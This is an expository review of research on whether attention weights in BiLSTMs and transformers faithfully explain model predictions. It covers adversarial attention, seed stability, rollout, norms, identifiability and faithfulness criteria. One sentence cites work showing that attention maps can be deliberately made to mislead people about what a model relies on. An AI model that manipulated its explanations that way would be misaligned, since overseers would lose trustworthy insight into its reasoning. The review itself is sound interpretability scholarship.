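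After the discussion, Jain and Wallace revised their paper. In the first version, they wrote about transparency and "meaningful explanations" without making clear which kind of explanation they meant. In the later version, they ask what should hold if attention is a "faithful explanation" and limit their negative finding to BiLSTMs with standard attention. They also added an appendix on why they froze the attention weights when computing gradients, but kept the title. Under the "faithful" standard, a heatmap is not a good enough explanation just because readers find it convincing. The limit to BiLSTMs excludes the simpler networks, in which attention had agreed better with gradients.

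Wiegreffe and Pinter responded to the revised version with their own paper in August 2019. They based their code on what Jain and Wallace had released, and they thank the two for it and for their part in the online discussion. They do not challenge the correlation experiments, although Pinter's post had questioned the measure. They say that gradients and leave-one-out importance correlate well with each other. Jain's reply to Pinter had raised that check, which may be why they dropped his objection.

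### The two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive". A scoring function computes the attention weights, and it is trained together with the encoder and the final layer. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from these components and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. They had therefore not shown that a network could produce those alternative weights.

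For the three-word review "funny, tender, overlong", attention weights of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 gave the same score as the original weights. To produce weights close to these, an attention scoring function would have to rate "tender" far above "funny", using the same parameters it uses for every other review. In another review, those parameters might put a large weight on a misleading word. A single network may therefore be unable to produce thousands of such alternatives, even if each one leaves the score of its own text unchanged.

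This objection is strong against Jain and Wallace's claim that the alternative weights are equally plausible explanations, because weights that no network computed can't describe how a network reached its output. It matters less if the question is only whether the prediction depends on the weights, since changing them by hand and watching the output is an ordinary way to test that. The objection therefore weakens the adversarial search more than the shuffling results.

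The second objection is that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". Wiegreffe and Pinter write that people offer attention weights as an explanation, "not the explanation", so finding another set of weights doesn't refute the first. They add that other sets were bound to exist when a classifier reduces the 179 words of an average IMDB review to one score. The weights only have to sum to 1 and keep that score, so they can move in 177 independent directions without changing the prediction. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they have some room to move in each direction. The three-word review has one such direction, since weight can shift between "funny" and "tender" as long as the two add up to 0.9.

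With $K$ labels and a text of $T$ words, the weights can change in only $T-K$ directions, because they have to preserve $K-1$ scores rather than one. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights changed the answers much less for questions on news articles, the most open-ended of the tasks. They also find it unsurprising that, in the question-answering examples Jain and Wallace printed, the adversarial weights moved to another occurrence of the correct word.

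However, counting the directions in which the weights can move doesn't show how far they can move. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) notes that moving weight around within the same set of words already gives infinitely many alternatives, and many of these would leave a reader with much the same impression. The counting argument makes it unsurprising that alternatives exist, but it doesn't by itself explain the near-maximal distances that Jain and Wallace found.

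One can also use the count against attention. In a discussion of transformers, *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that if predictions don't determine the weights, one can't explain a prediction by claiming it would have differed with different weights. The paper is right that this claim doesn't hold in general, even for the three-word review, but its argument is too strong for particular shifts of weight. Moving the large weight from "funny" to "overlong" reverses that decision, though the heatmap alone doesn't show this.

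Whether an explanation must be unique depends on what people want from it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, imagine an AI system that forecasts rain because it believes that the god of thunder is angry. An explanation based on atmospheric pressure would be more plausible, but the one about the god would be faithful, and the system's designer would badly need to know it. If plausibility is enough, several explanations can be acceptable, and only studies with people, which Jain and Wallace had not run, can rank them.

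The second objection is much weaker for faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter come close to saying so. They accept that the demand for a unique explanation is well defined in this case, and they see value in the idea of testing alternative weights. Their conference slides even list exclusive explanations as part of faithful explainability. Since the revised critique was explicitly about faithfulness, the objection did not apply to much of it. The remaining problem, which Jain had raised in reply, is whether attention shows which of several valid causes the model used.

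### Uniform weights and random seeds

Besides raising the two objections, Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They ran these on BiLSTM classifiers with one attention layer, using six of Jain and Wallace's seven binary classification datasets. They left out the seventh, a set of tweets about drug reactions, because some of the tweets were no longer online. They left natural language inference and question answering to future work and did not test a transformer.

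In the first test they retrained each network with all attention weights fixed at the same value, $1/T$. They argue that if the network does just as well this way, the learned weights aren't worth using for any explanation. The table gives F1 scores for the positive label. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the network finds, and its maximum is 1.

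| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the film review sentences as a borderline case, although the loss there was only 0.001 larger than for the hockey and baseball posts. For the datasets they dropped, they conceded the critics' conclusion, since any published heatmaps for those classifiers would have shown weights that hardly mattered.

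The test's weakness is that retraining produces a different network. A BiLSTM trained without learned attention can adapt by putting what the final layer needs into all of its hidden states. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the task doesn't require attention, but the original network may still rely on its attention. Jain and Wallace checked this more directly by shuffling the original network's attention weights.

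The second test supplied a baseline that Jain and Wallace had lacked. They had reported very large Jensen-Shannon divergences (JSD) between original and adversarial attention weights, but nobody knew how much these weights would differ between two ordinary networks trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with eight seeds and measured the largest divergence from the original attention weights for each text. On the film review sentences, the weights were "surprisingly robust" to the seed. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much between seeds that the adversarial results for those patients look less impressive.

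Variation between random seeds made Wiegreffe and Pinter less impressed by adversarial weights, but Madhyastha and Jain (2019) saw it as a reason to distrust attention as an explanation. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (Rishabh, not Sarthak) ran a similar comparison a month later, using Jain and Wallace's code and most of their datasets. They trained each network with ten seeds, and some with 100. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words changed from one seed to another. In one example, two convolutional classifiers both gave the correct label with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Results on the diabetes records were especially unstable, and BiLSTMs were somewhat less stable than convolutional networks.

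Which reading is right depends on whether networks with different seeds reach their predictions in the same way. Two very different heatmaps can each be faithful to their own network only if the networks work differently. Madhyastha and Jain found that gradients and the importance measure LIME also changed with the seed, which suggests that the networks came to depend on different words. But Madhyastha and Jain's gradients weren't fully independent evidence because, unlike Jain and Wallace's, they included each word's effect on the attention weights. Madhyastha and Jain also found that averaging a network's parameters over the course of training lowered the divergence between the attention weights of differently seeded convolutional networks by about 60%.

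### An adversary that is a whole network

To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while computing different attention weights. For each text, training lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)=\sum_t\alpha_{a,t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}.$$

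The first term is the total variation distance (TVD) between the two models' predictions, so lowering it brings the adversary's predictions closer to the original's. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, from which the JSD is built, and its minus sign means that training pushes the adversary's weights away from the original ones. $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions may change in exchange for more distant weights. The correct labels don't appear in the formula. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, training has to find a single set of parameters for all texts, and the adversary is tested on texts it wasn't trained on.

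It succeeded on all four remaining datasets. For each, Wiegreffe and Pinter picked the adversary with the highest F1 among those whose attention weights differed from the originals by an average JSD of at least 0.4. The middle column of the table shows these matched adversaries. The last column shows the results for a $\lambda$ of 0.001, which is larger than the value used for any of the matched adversaries.

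| Dataset | Original F1 | Matched adversary: F1, TVD, JSD | Adversary with λ = 0.001: F1, TVD, JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775, 0.015, 0.409 | 0.690, 0.051, 0.646 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.942, 0.017, 0.481 | 0.938, 0.030, 0.576 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.823, 0.036, 0.514 | 0.815, 0.038, 0.623 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.906, 0.014, 0.405 | 0.905, 0.022, 0.615 |

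The matched adversaries predict about as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that their heatmaps are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several. But this comparison only extends to a JSD of about 0.4. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results include an IMDB adversary with an average JSD of 0.691, almost the maximum of 0.693. Its weights hardly overlapped with the original ones, yet its F1 was 0.888, which is 0.014 below the original's and slightly above that of the network with uniform weights. Jain and Wallace's central finding therefore also holds for complete networks on film reviews.

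Wiegreffe and Pinter then plotted the change in predictions (TVD) against the change in attention weights (JSD) as $\lambda$ varied. A convex curve, which stays low and rises only late, means the weights can change considerably with little effect on the predictions, which supports Jain and Wallace. If the curve is concave, climbing steeply from the start, even modest changes to the weights alter the predictions substantially, which supports using attention as explanation. Most of the curves were convex, and Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this supports the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate. On the film review sentences, the adversary could increase the JSD almost freely without any further change in its predictions.

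Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search made manipulation look much easier than it is. Its results lay well below the curves because it reached the same divergence with a much smaller change in the predictions, which they call a "considerable exaggeration". The diabetes dataset was again the clearest exception to the convex shape, with a nearly concave curve. Only about a fifth of the patients in its test set have the diagnosis, which helps to explain how a modest average TVD of 0.051 could accompany a large fall in F1, from 0.775 to 0.690.

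There was no agreed threshold for how steep a curve has to be. In their 2019 slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter read a fast rise as support for attention as a faithful explanation. Four years later, Jain and Wiegreffe offered a second reading. They noted that the changes in prediction are small even where the curve rises fast, and that the attention weights vary a lot between seeds anyway, so even these curves may not support attention as an explanation.

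Training an adversary also addresses a somewhat different question from Jain and Wallace's, which was whether a given network's prediction was compatible with other attention weights. The adversary has its own encoder and final layer, so it shows that another network can make the same predictions with other weights. This undermines the original heatmap only if networks with the same predictions must also work in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg made explicit in 2020.

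### Weights as guides for a simpler model

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter handed the attention weights to a model that can't see context. It transforms each word's embedding $x_t$ separately and averages the results with weights copied from elsewhere:

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t\tanh(Wx_t+b)\Big).$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ stay fixed in training and testing, and the model learns only $\theta$, $W$ and $b$. If the copied weights are arbitrary, they should not help the model much. In a comparison version, the model learns its own attention weights, also from single words. The table gives the F1 scores.

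| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anemia | Film review sentences | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple model scored higher with the BiLSTM's weights than with the ones it had learned itself. On the IMDB reviews, the BiLSTM's weights raised its score to 0.905, level with the BiLSTM's own. The adversary's weights lowered it to 0.700, far below the result for uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model, and that the adversarial weights don't capture it. This is their best evidence that the original weights aren't arbitrary.

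The test provides much weaker evidence that the weights are faithful, because weights that help a second model need not show what the first one used. The BiLSTM processes the entire text before it assigns any weights, so the weights can encode its prediction. Suppose it put all its attention on a comma whenever it classified a review as positive and on a full stop whenever it classified one as negative. The simple model would learn to associate attention on commas with positive reviews and would match the BiLSTM's accuracy, but a heatmap of the weights wouldn't show which words had led to the prediction. Nothing suggests that the real weights worked this way, but the test couldn't detect it if they did.

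The failure of the adversary's weights is ambiguous for a similar reason. The IMDB adversary itself had an F1 of 0.905, as high as the original network's, but its weights were nearly useless to a model that processes each word separately. The adversary could still perform well because its BiLSTM had already combined information from different words in its hidden states. The weights may therefore correctly describe which hidden states the adversary used and still be a bad guide to which words mattered. That would support the critics' complaint about heatmaps at least as much as the rebuttal.

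The guide test also used stronger adversaries ($\lambda=0.001$) than the matched ones ($\lambda$ between 0.0002 and 0.0008), which show how well an adversary can imitate the original. For diabetes, the stronger adversary's own score had fallen to 0.690, so it was no longer a good imitation, and this may explain part of the drop from 0.753 to 0.503. Even so, its weights were better guides than uniform ones. On the anemia records, the adversarial weights did no harm. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and the few telltale words, which kept the adversary's weights closer to the original ones. The comparison is sound for the two film datasets, where the stronger adversaries still predicted well. It is unknown whether the matched adversaries would also have been poor guides.

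Each of the four tests requires training another network, which is either a model with uniform attention weights, a model with a new random seed, an adversary, or a model without context. Jain and Wallace's shuffling test and Serrano and Smith's erasure test instead intervened on the network that produced the heatmap. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests are better at showing whether attention learns something useful on a given task than at showing whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

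### What both sides accepted by late 2019

The double negative in the rebuttal's title is accurate, because Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim that attention is explanation. They write that they have confirmed that adversarial weights exist for BiLSTMs on some tasks, and that this should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. They think this doesn't undermine earlier work that offered heatmaps only as plausible explanations. Jain, one of the critics, had agreed that several valid causes can exist and that the weights belong to a trained component. The revised "Attention is not Explanation" no longer suggested, except in its title, that its results held for attention in general.

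Both sides also found that how well attention serves as an explanation depends on the data. In both sets of experiments, attention looked most like an explanation for patients with diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter told their conference audience in November 2019 that the results were "highly task-dependent". They recommended that researchers first check whether a task needs attention and how much the attention weights vary between random seeds. Jain and Wiegreffe later listed this dependence on dataset and model among the two sides' points of agreement, along with the aim of explaining individual predictions faithfully.

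Wiegreffe and Pinter also agreed that reading a BiLSTM's attention weights as weights on words is misleading. In their account for general readers, they describe a vector at the word "movie" that is only 80% "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good".

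## From recurrent networks to transformers, 2019 to 2022

By the end of 2019 most new language models were transformers, and neither side of the exchange had tested one. Researchers came to study mostly BERT, a transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words. BERT processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

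The BiLSTM results might not have carried over to transformers, where attention weights could be either more or less useful as explanations. A recurrent network mixes information between words before attention is applied, so the classifier can often perform well with almost any attention weights. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so the weights ought to matter more. But they are also harder to interpret, because the vectors that a late layer averages no longer represent single words, and BERT-base has 144 heads to examine. Brunner, Liu and colleagues noted in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that the earlier critiques had focused on recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, and they studied BERT instead.

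### How the answer depends on the task

Part of the disagreement concerned tasks rather than types of network. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues compared networks that classify single texts, networks that read two texts, and networks that translate. Most were still recurrent. They set the attention weights equal, either from the start of training or only afterwards, and also shuffled the weights of trained networks. The table shows accuracy in percent, or BLEU for translation, and the change in points.

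| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business or world news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions on CNN news | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

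On film reviews, a network trained with equal attention weights scored less than a point below one trained with learned weights, but replacing learned weights with equal ones after training lowered the score by 6.3 points. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results from retrained networks therefore underestimate how much the original networks used their attention. Even so, the losses on single texts are small compared with the other losses.

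Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights are interpretable when they depend on a second text, or on the translation so far. With a single text, each word's score depends only on its own hidden state. They argue that the layer then acts as a gate, which lets some states through more than others, and that its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. But a gate's settings might still be a fair guide to what a network used. The drop in accuracy on inference also follows largely from the network's design. Its final layer receives an average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects the result only through the attention scores. Making the weights equal removes that effect, and accuracy drops to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The network clearly needs its attention layer, but this doesn't establish that the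 words with the highest weights are the reasons for its answer.

Annotators also judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews, they said yes in 84% of cases, yet 84% of the predictions were still correct after the weights were shuffled. For a set of simple reasoning questions, they said yes in 98.5% of cases, and only 24% of the predictions were correct after shuffling. The heatmaps for film reviews were therefore plausible, but the predictions depended little on the weights they showed.

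Shuffling attention weights damaged the performance of self-attention models such as BERT, but this is only weak evidence that their heatmaps explain their predictions. Shuffling the weights in every head mixes the wrong vectors at every position, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any from training.

### Mixing across layers

Both sides in 2019 had accepted that a BiLSTM's hidden state doesn't belong to one word. In a transformer, every layer mixes the positions again. Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly the vector $e_j^l$, at position $j$ after layer $l$, responds to a small change in each input token $x_i$, as a share of its response to all of them:

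$$c^l_{i,j}=\frac{\lVert\partial e^l_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial e^l_j/\partial x_k\rVert}.$$

Across 408 sentence pairs, the median contribution of an input token to the vector at its own position in BERT-base was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions. So when an attention heatmap from a late layer shows a large weight on "movie", the weight is on a vector to which "movie" itself typically contributes about a tenth.

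A tenth is still a large share, since the inputs averaged 58 tokens and equal shares would be under 2%. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover each token from its vector by finding the closest match among the tokens of the same input. It identified 93% of tokens correctly in the last layer. A late vector therefore usually retains enough information to identify the word at its position, although it is mostly sensitive to other words. Labeling a late position with its word is fair as long as readers don't take the label as a full description of what the vector contains. The shares are computed from gradients, whose reliability as a measure of importance had been in question since Jain and Wallace.

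If attention does the mixing, the weights in the lower layers should help to trace it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do so. Each layer of a transformer adds the output of its heads to the vector already at the position. They therefore average the weights over the heads and give half of the total to the position itself. With $W_l$ for the table of averaged weights in layer $l$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, attention rollout is

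$$A_l=\tfrac12W_l+\tfrac12I,\qquad \tilde A_l=A_lA_{l-1}\cdots A_1.$$

Take the text "not good" and two layers. In the first layer, let "good" put all its weight on "not", and let "not" put 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on "good". After the halving, the vector at "good" is half "not" and half "good", and the one at "not" is 0.9 "not" and 0.1 "good". In the second layer, let "good" put 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on "not", which the halving turns into 0.9 and 0.1. The share of "not" in the final vector at "good" is then

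$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.9=0.54.$$

The second-layer heatmap would show "good" as dark and "not" as pale, while rollout gives "not" slightly more than half the weight. The other method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between a late position and each input word.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a small transformer with six layers of eight heads. The model predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". In 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the prediction. The table shows the average Spearman rank correlation (which also runs from −1 to 1) between this effect and each version of attention.

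| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, using rollout or flow to trace the attention weights back to the words more than doubles the correlation. However, raw weights from the first layer (first column), where each vector still represents one word, do about as well as rollout or flow after six layers.

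The gain also nearly vanished on a larger model. For DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, the last-layer correlation with gradients on 100 film review sentences was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and used no benchmark independent of the model. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn that they make many simplifying assumptions. Rollout assumes that a position's old vector and the output of the heads always contribute equally to its new vector, and that each vector a head averages contributes in proportion to its attention weight.

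### Large weights on short vectors

The last of these assumptions often fails, because a head transforms each vector before averaging. If $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(x_j).$$

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured the length of each product, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, rather than the weight alone. Besides words, BERT's inputs contain two kinds of special token: an opening marker, whose final vector classifiers use for the prediction, and a separator after each text. Suppose a head reads two words and a separator as follows.

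| Token | Weight | Length of vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "funny" | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| "overlong" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

A heatmap would show the separator dark and both words pale, although "funny" contributes about nine times as much as the separator. The numbers exaggerate the effect. The lengths ranged from about 1 to 13 in the BERT-base head where they varied most.

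Kevin Clark and colleagues had found that many BERT heads put very large weights on the separator, and that changing those weights barely affected BERT's predictions. They guessed that a head puts its weight there when there is nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and found support for this. The separator's vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heatmaps had given the most prominence to a token that contributed little.

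For ordinary words the same correlation was only −0.06, so the lengths of their vectors do not systematically cancel out their weights. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, while the weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT thus gives common words less influence through their shorter vectors, which a heatmap of the weights does not show.

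Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and compared its attention with word pairs that people had marked as corresponding. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest contribution gave 25.0%. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The transformer's error rates are for matching source words to the English word it has just received as input. For the word it is about to produce, which Bahdanau and colleagues used in their plots, the error rates in the best layer were 47.7% and 41.4%. Someone who took such a plot at face value would often match a source word to the English word after the correct one.

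Length is also an incomplete measure. Two long contributions in opposite directions can cancel out, and a head's output may have no effect on the final prediction. Better agreement with human word pairs does not show that the measure is faithful either.

### Different weights with the same output

Even someone who knew a head's exact output could not always work out its weights. Brunner and colleagues proved this by counting equations. In BERT-base, a head turns each of the $n$ tokens into a value vector $v_j$ of 64 numbers, averages these vectors, and maps the average back to the width of the model. Now add a small amount $\varepsilon\delta_j$ to each weight $\alpha_j$ at one position. The output stays exactly the same, and the weights still sum to 1, if

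$$\sum_j\delta_jv_j=0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_j\delta_j=0.$$

The first condition gives 64 equations, one for each dimension of the value vectors, and the second gives one more. With $n$ unknowns, 65 equations leave at least $n-65$ independent solutions, so a nonzero $\delta$ always exists when there are at least 66 tokens. Softmax weights are positive, and they stay positive if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The head's output doesn't change, so neither does anything the model computes from it, including the prediction.

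Wiegreffe and Pinter had counted directions the same way for a single classifier, but their classifier had to preserve only one score, while a head has to preserve 64 numbers. A text of 179 tokens therefore leaves about 114 directions in a head, compared with 177 in the classifier. Texts of up to 65 tokens generally leave none, so the proof doesn't apply to most single sentences. The proof also shows little about how far the weights can move. Brunner and colleagues note that movement in a direction is highly confined if it lowers a weight already close to zero.

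A head also cannot produce every set of weights. It computes its scores by multiplying query vectors with key vectors, and in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the proof ignores this step. With 64 numbers in each query and key, the table of scores can have at most 64 independent rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer on the IMDB reviews, sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every alternative would have required more than 64 independent rows, so the head could not have produced it.

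This is the same as Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection, applied to a transformer, but it does not show that the weights are unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternative weights at random and may have missed the ones a head could produce, and they still regard the weights as "prone to be non-unique". As a remedy, they gave the value vectors as many dimensions as the longest text has tokens, which did not reduce the accuracy of small transformers on ten classification datasets.

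Brunner and colleagues instead subtracted the part of the attention weights that the value vectors cancel exactly, and called the remainder effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared it with ordinary attention in BERT-base on five tasks. Vertical stripes in a heatmap indicate that many positions attend to the same special token. On one inference task, 27.9% of the ordinary attention heatmaps showed only such stripes, compared with 11.5% of the effective attention heatmaps. The separator lost its prominence on four of the five tasks, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that it contributes little. The opening marker remained prominent, although they had found that its contribution was also small.

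The two corrections differ because effective attention removes only the part of the attention weights whose contributions to the output cancel completely. In a text of up to 64 tokens, it is generally identical to ordinary attention, even when a large weight is assigned to a very short vector. Its values can also be negative, so they are harder to interpret as shares.

### Attempts to make attention more faithful

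Other researchers tried to change the networks so that their heatmaps would become better explanations. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Martin Tutek and Jan Šnajder trace the trouble with BiLSTMs to the training task. A classifier only has to get the label right, so nothing makes the hidden state at a word retain information about that word. They tried two additions to the training. One, which they call tying, penalizes the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of its word,

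$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_t\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ here sets the strength of the penalty. The other has the network predict randomly masked words as well as the label.

In their main test, they replaced the attention weights of the trained networks with equal or shuffled ones. If the prediction depends on the weights, the F1 score should fall. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

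| Dataset | Training | F1 | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Ordinary | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 |
| | Tying | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
| | Masked words | 87.5 | −22.8 | −26.5 |
| Film review sentences | Ordinary | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 |
| | Tying | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 |
| | Masked words | 82.8 | −5.9 | −15.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by about one point but made the predictions far more dependent on the attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder found a likely reason by passing single hidden states to the final layer. In an ordinary network, the state at a neutral word could give nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence, so it hardly mattered which words received the attention weight. After tying, the states at neutral words gave predictions much closer to even odds.

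A heatmap can be faithful only if the model depends on the attention weights, but even then it could highlight the wrong words. Tying also helped less in deeper networks. With three recurrent layers instead of one, setting the weights equal lowered the tied network's score on the IMDB reviews by only 7.6 points. Tutek and Šnajder call their methods "by no means foolproof". They also cite the risk, shown by Pruthi and colleagues in 2020, that someone could deliberately make attention maps mislead people about what a model relies on.

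Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, kept the hidden states unchanged and gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score $s_i$ that is the same in every context. The vector for the text becomes $\sum_i\alpha_is_ih_i$. They ran erasure tests on five datasets with five encoders, including BERT, removing words from the input itself. The table gives averages for the attention scoring function of Bahdanau and colleagues, without and with the simplest version of the new scores.

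| Ranking of the words | Share of words removed before the decision changed | Decisions changed by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 44% → 39% | 8.4% → 7.3% |
| Weight multiplied by its gradient | 32% → 17% | 11.7% → 14.0% |

Most of the gain came from multiplying the weights by their gradients. The weights alone improved slightly on one test and got slightly worse on the other. This makes sense because the gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes the new score $s_i$, while a heatmap of the weights omits it. The new networks' decisions may also be easier to change, which would explain some of the gain. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that rankings unrelated to attention also usually needed fewer removals in the new networks.

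Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) later tried to make attention more stable. Their method, *SEAT*, searches for substitute weights that keep the prediction and most of the top-ranked words but change little under small disturbances. When they replaced one word of a film review sentence with a close synonym, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new attention weights was 0.315 for an ordinary classifier built on BERT and almost zero for theirs. The method lowered F1 only from 0.912 to 0.907, and its weights did better on erasure tests. Stability alone would prove little, since a heatmap that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable. Keeping the original top-ranked words also preserves any mistakes among them. Like Chrysostomou and Aletras, Hu and colleagues modified a new attention layer placed on top of BERT, so neither study shows how to make the 144 heads inside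 BERT more faithful.

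## Defining and measuring faithfulness, 2020

By 2020, researchers had correlated attention weights with gradients, shuffled the weights, erased the words they highlighted and trained adversaries against them, but had not agreed on what these tests should measure. In a short opinion piece, Jacovi and Goldberg set rules for testing whether an explanation is faithful, identified the assumptions behind existing tests, and argued that a yes-or-no verdict was the wrong goal.

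They worried mainly that researchers confused faithfulness with plausibility, often without naming either. They imagined a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the program's actual reasoning, whereas an unconvincing one would at least put the judge on guard.

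### Guidelines for testing faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to state whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, and to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, because people who understood a model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful wouldn't need the explanation. This excludes ratings like those of the physician in the 2018 study of medical codes. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests that rely on the correct labels. A faithful explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and using the correct labels introduces assumptions about what the model should have done.

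In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it got 65.7% of them right. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model still gave its original answer 64% of the time. A person would consider the question essential, but for many of these answers a faithful heatmap would have to give it low importance.

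An explanation can help its users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though every heatmap would be unfaithful.

The remaining guideline is not to trust claims that a model is "inherently interpretable". Cynthia Rudin had argued that such models give more faithful explanations than methods applied to a black box afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this claim needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, which researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until the experiments of 2019.

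### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests. They did not endorse these assumptions, and left it to later work to determine whether they hold.

| Assumption | What it states | A test that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model assumption | Two models predict the same if and only if they reason the same way | Train a second model to copy the predictions and compare the explanations |
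| Prediction assumption | Given similar inputs, a model decides similarly if and only if it reasons similarly | Look for different explanations of similar inputs with the same output |
| Linearity assumption | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Erase the highlighted parts and see whether the output changes |

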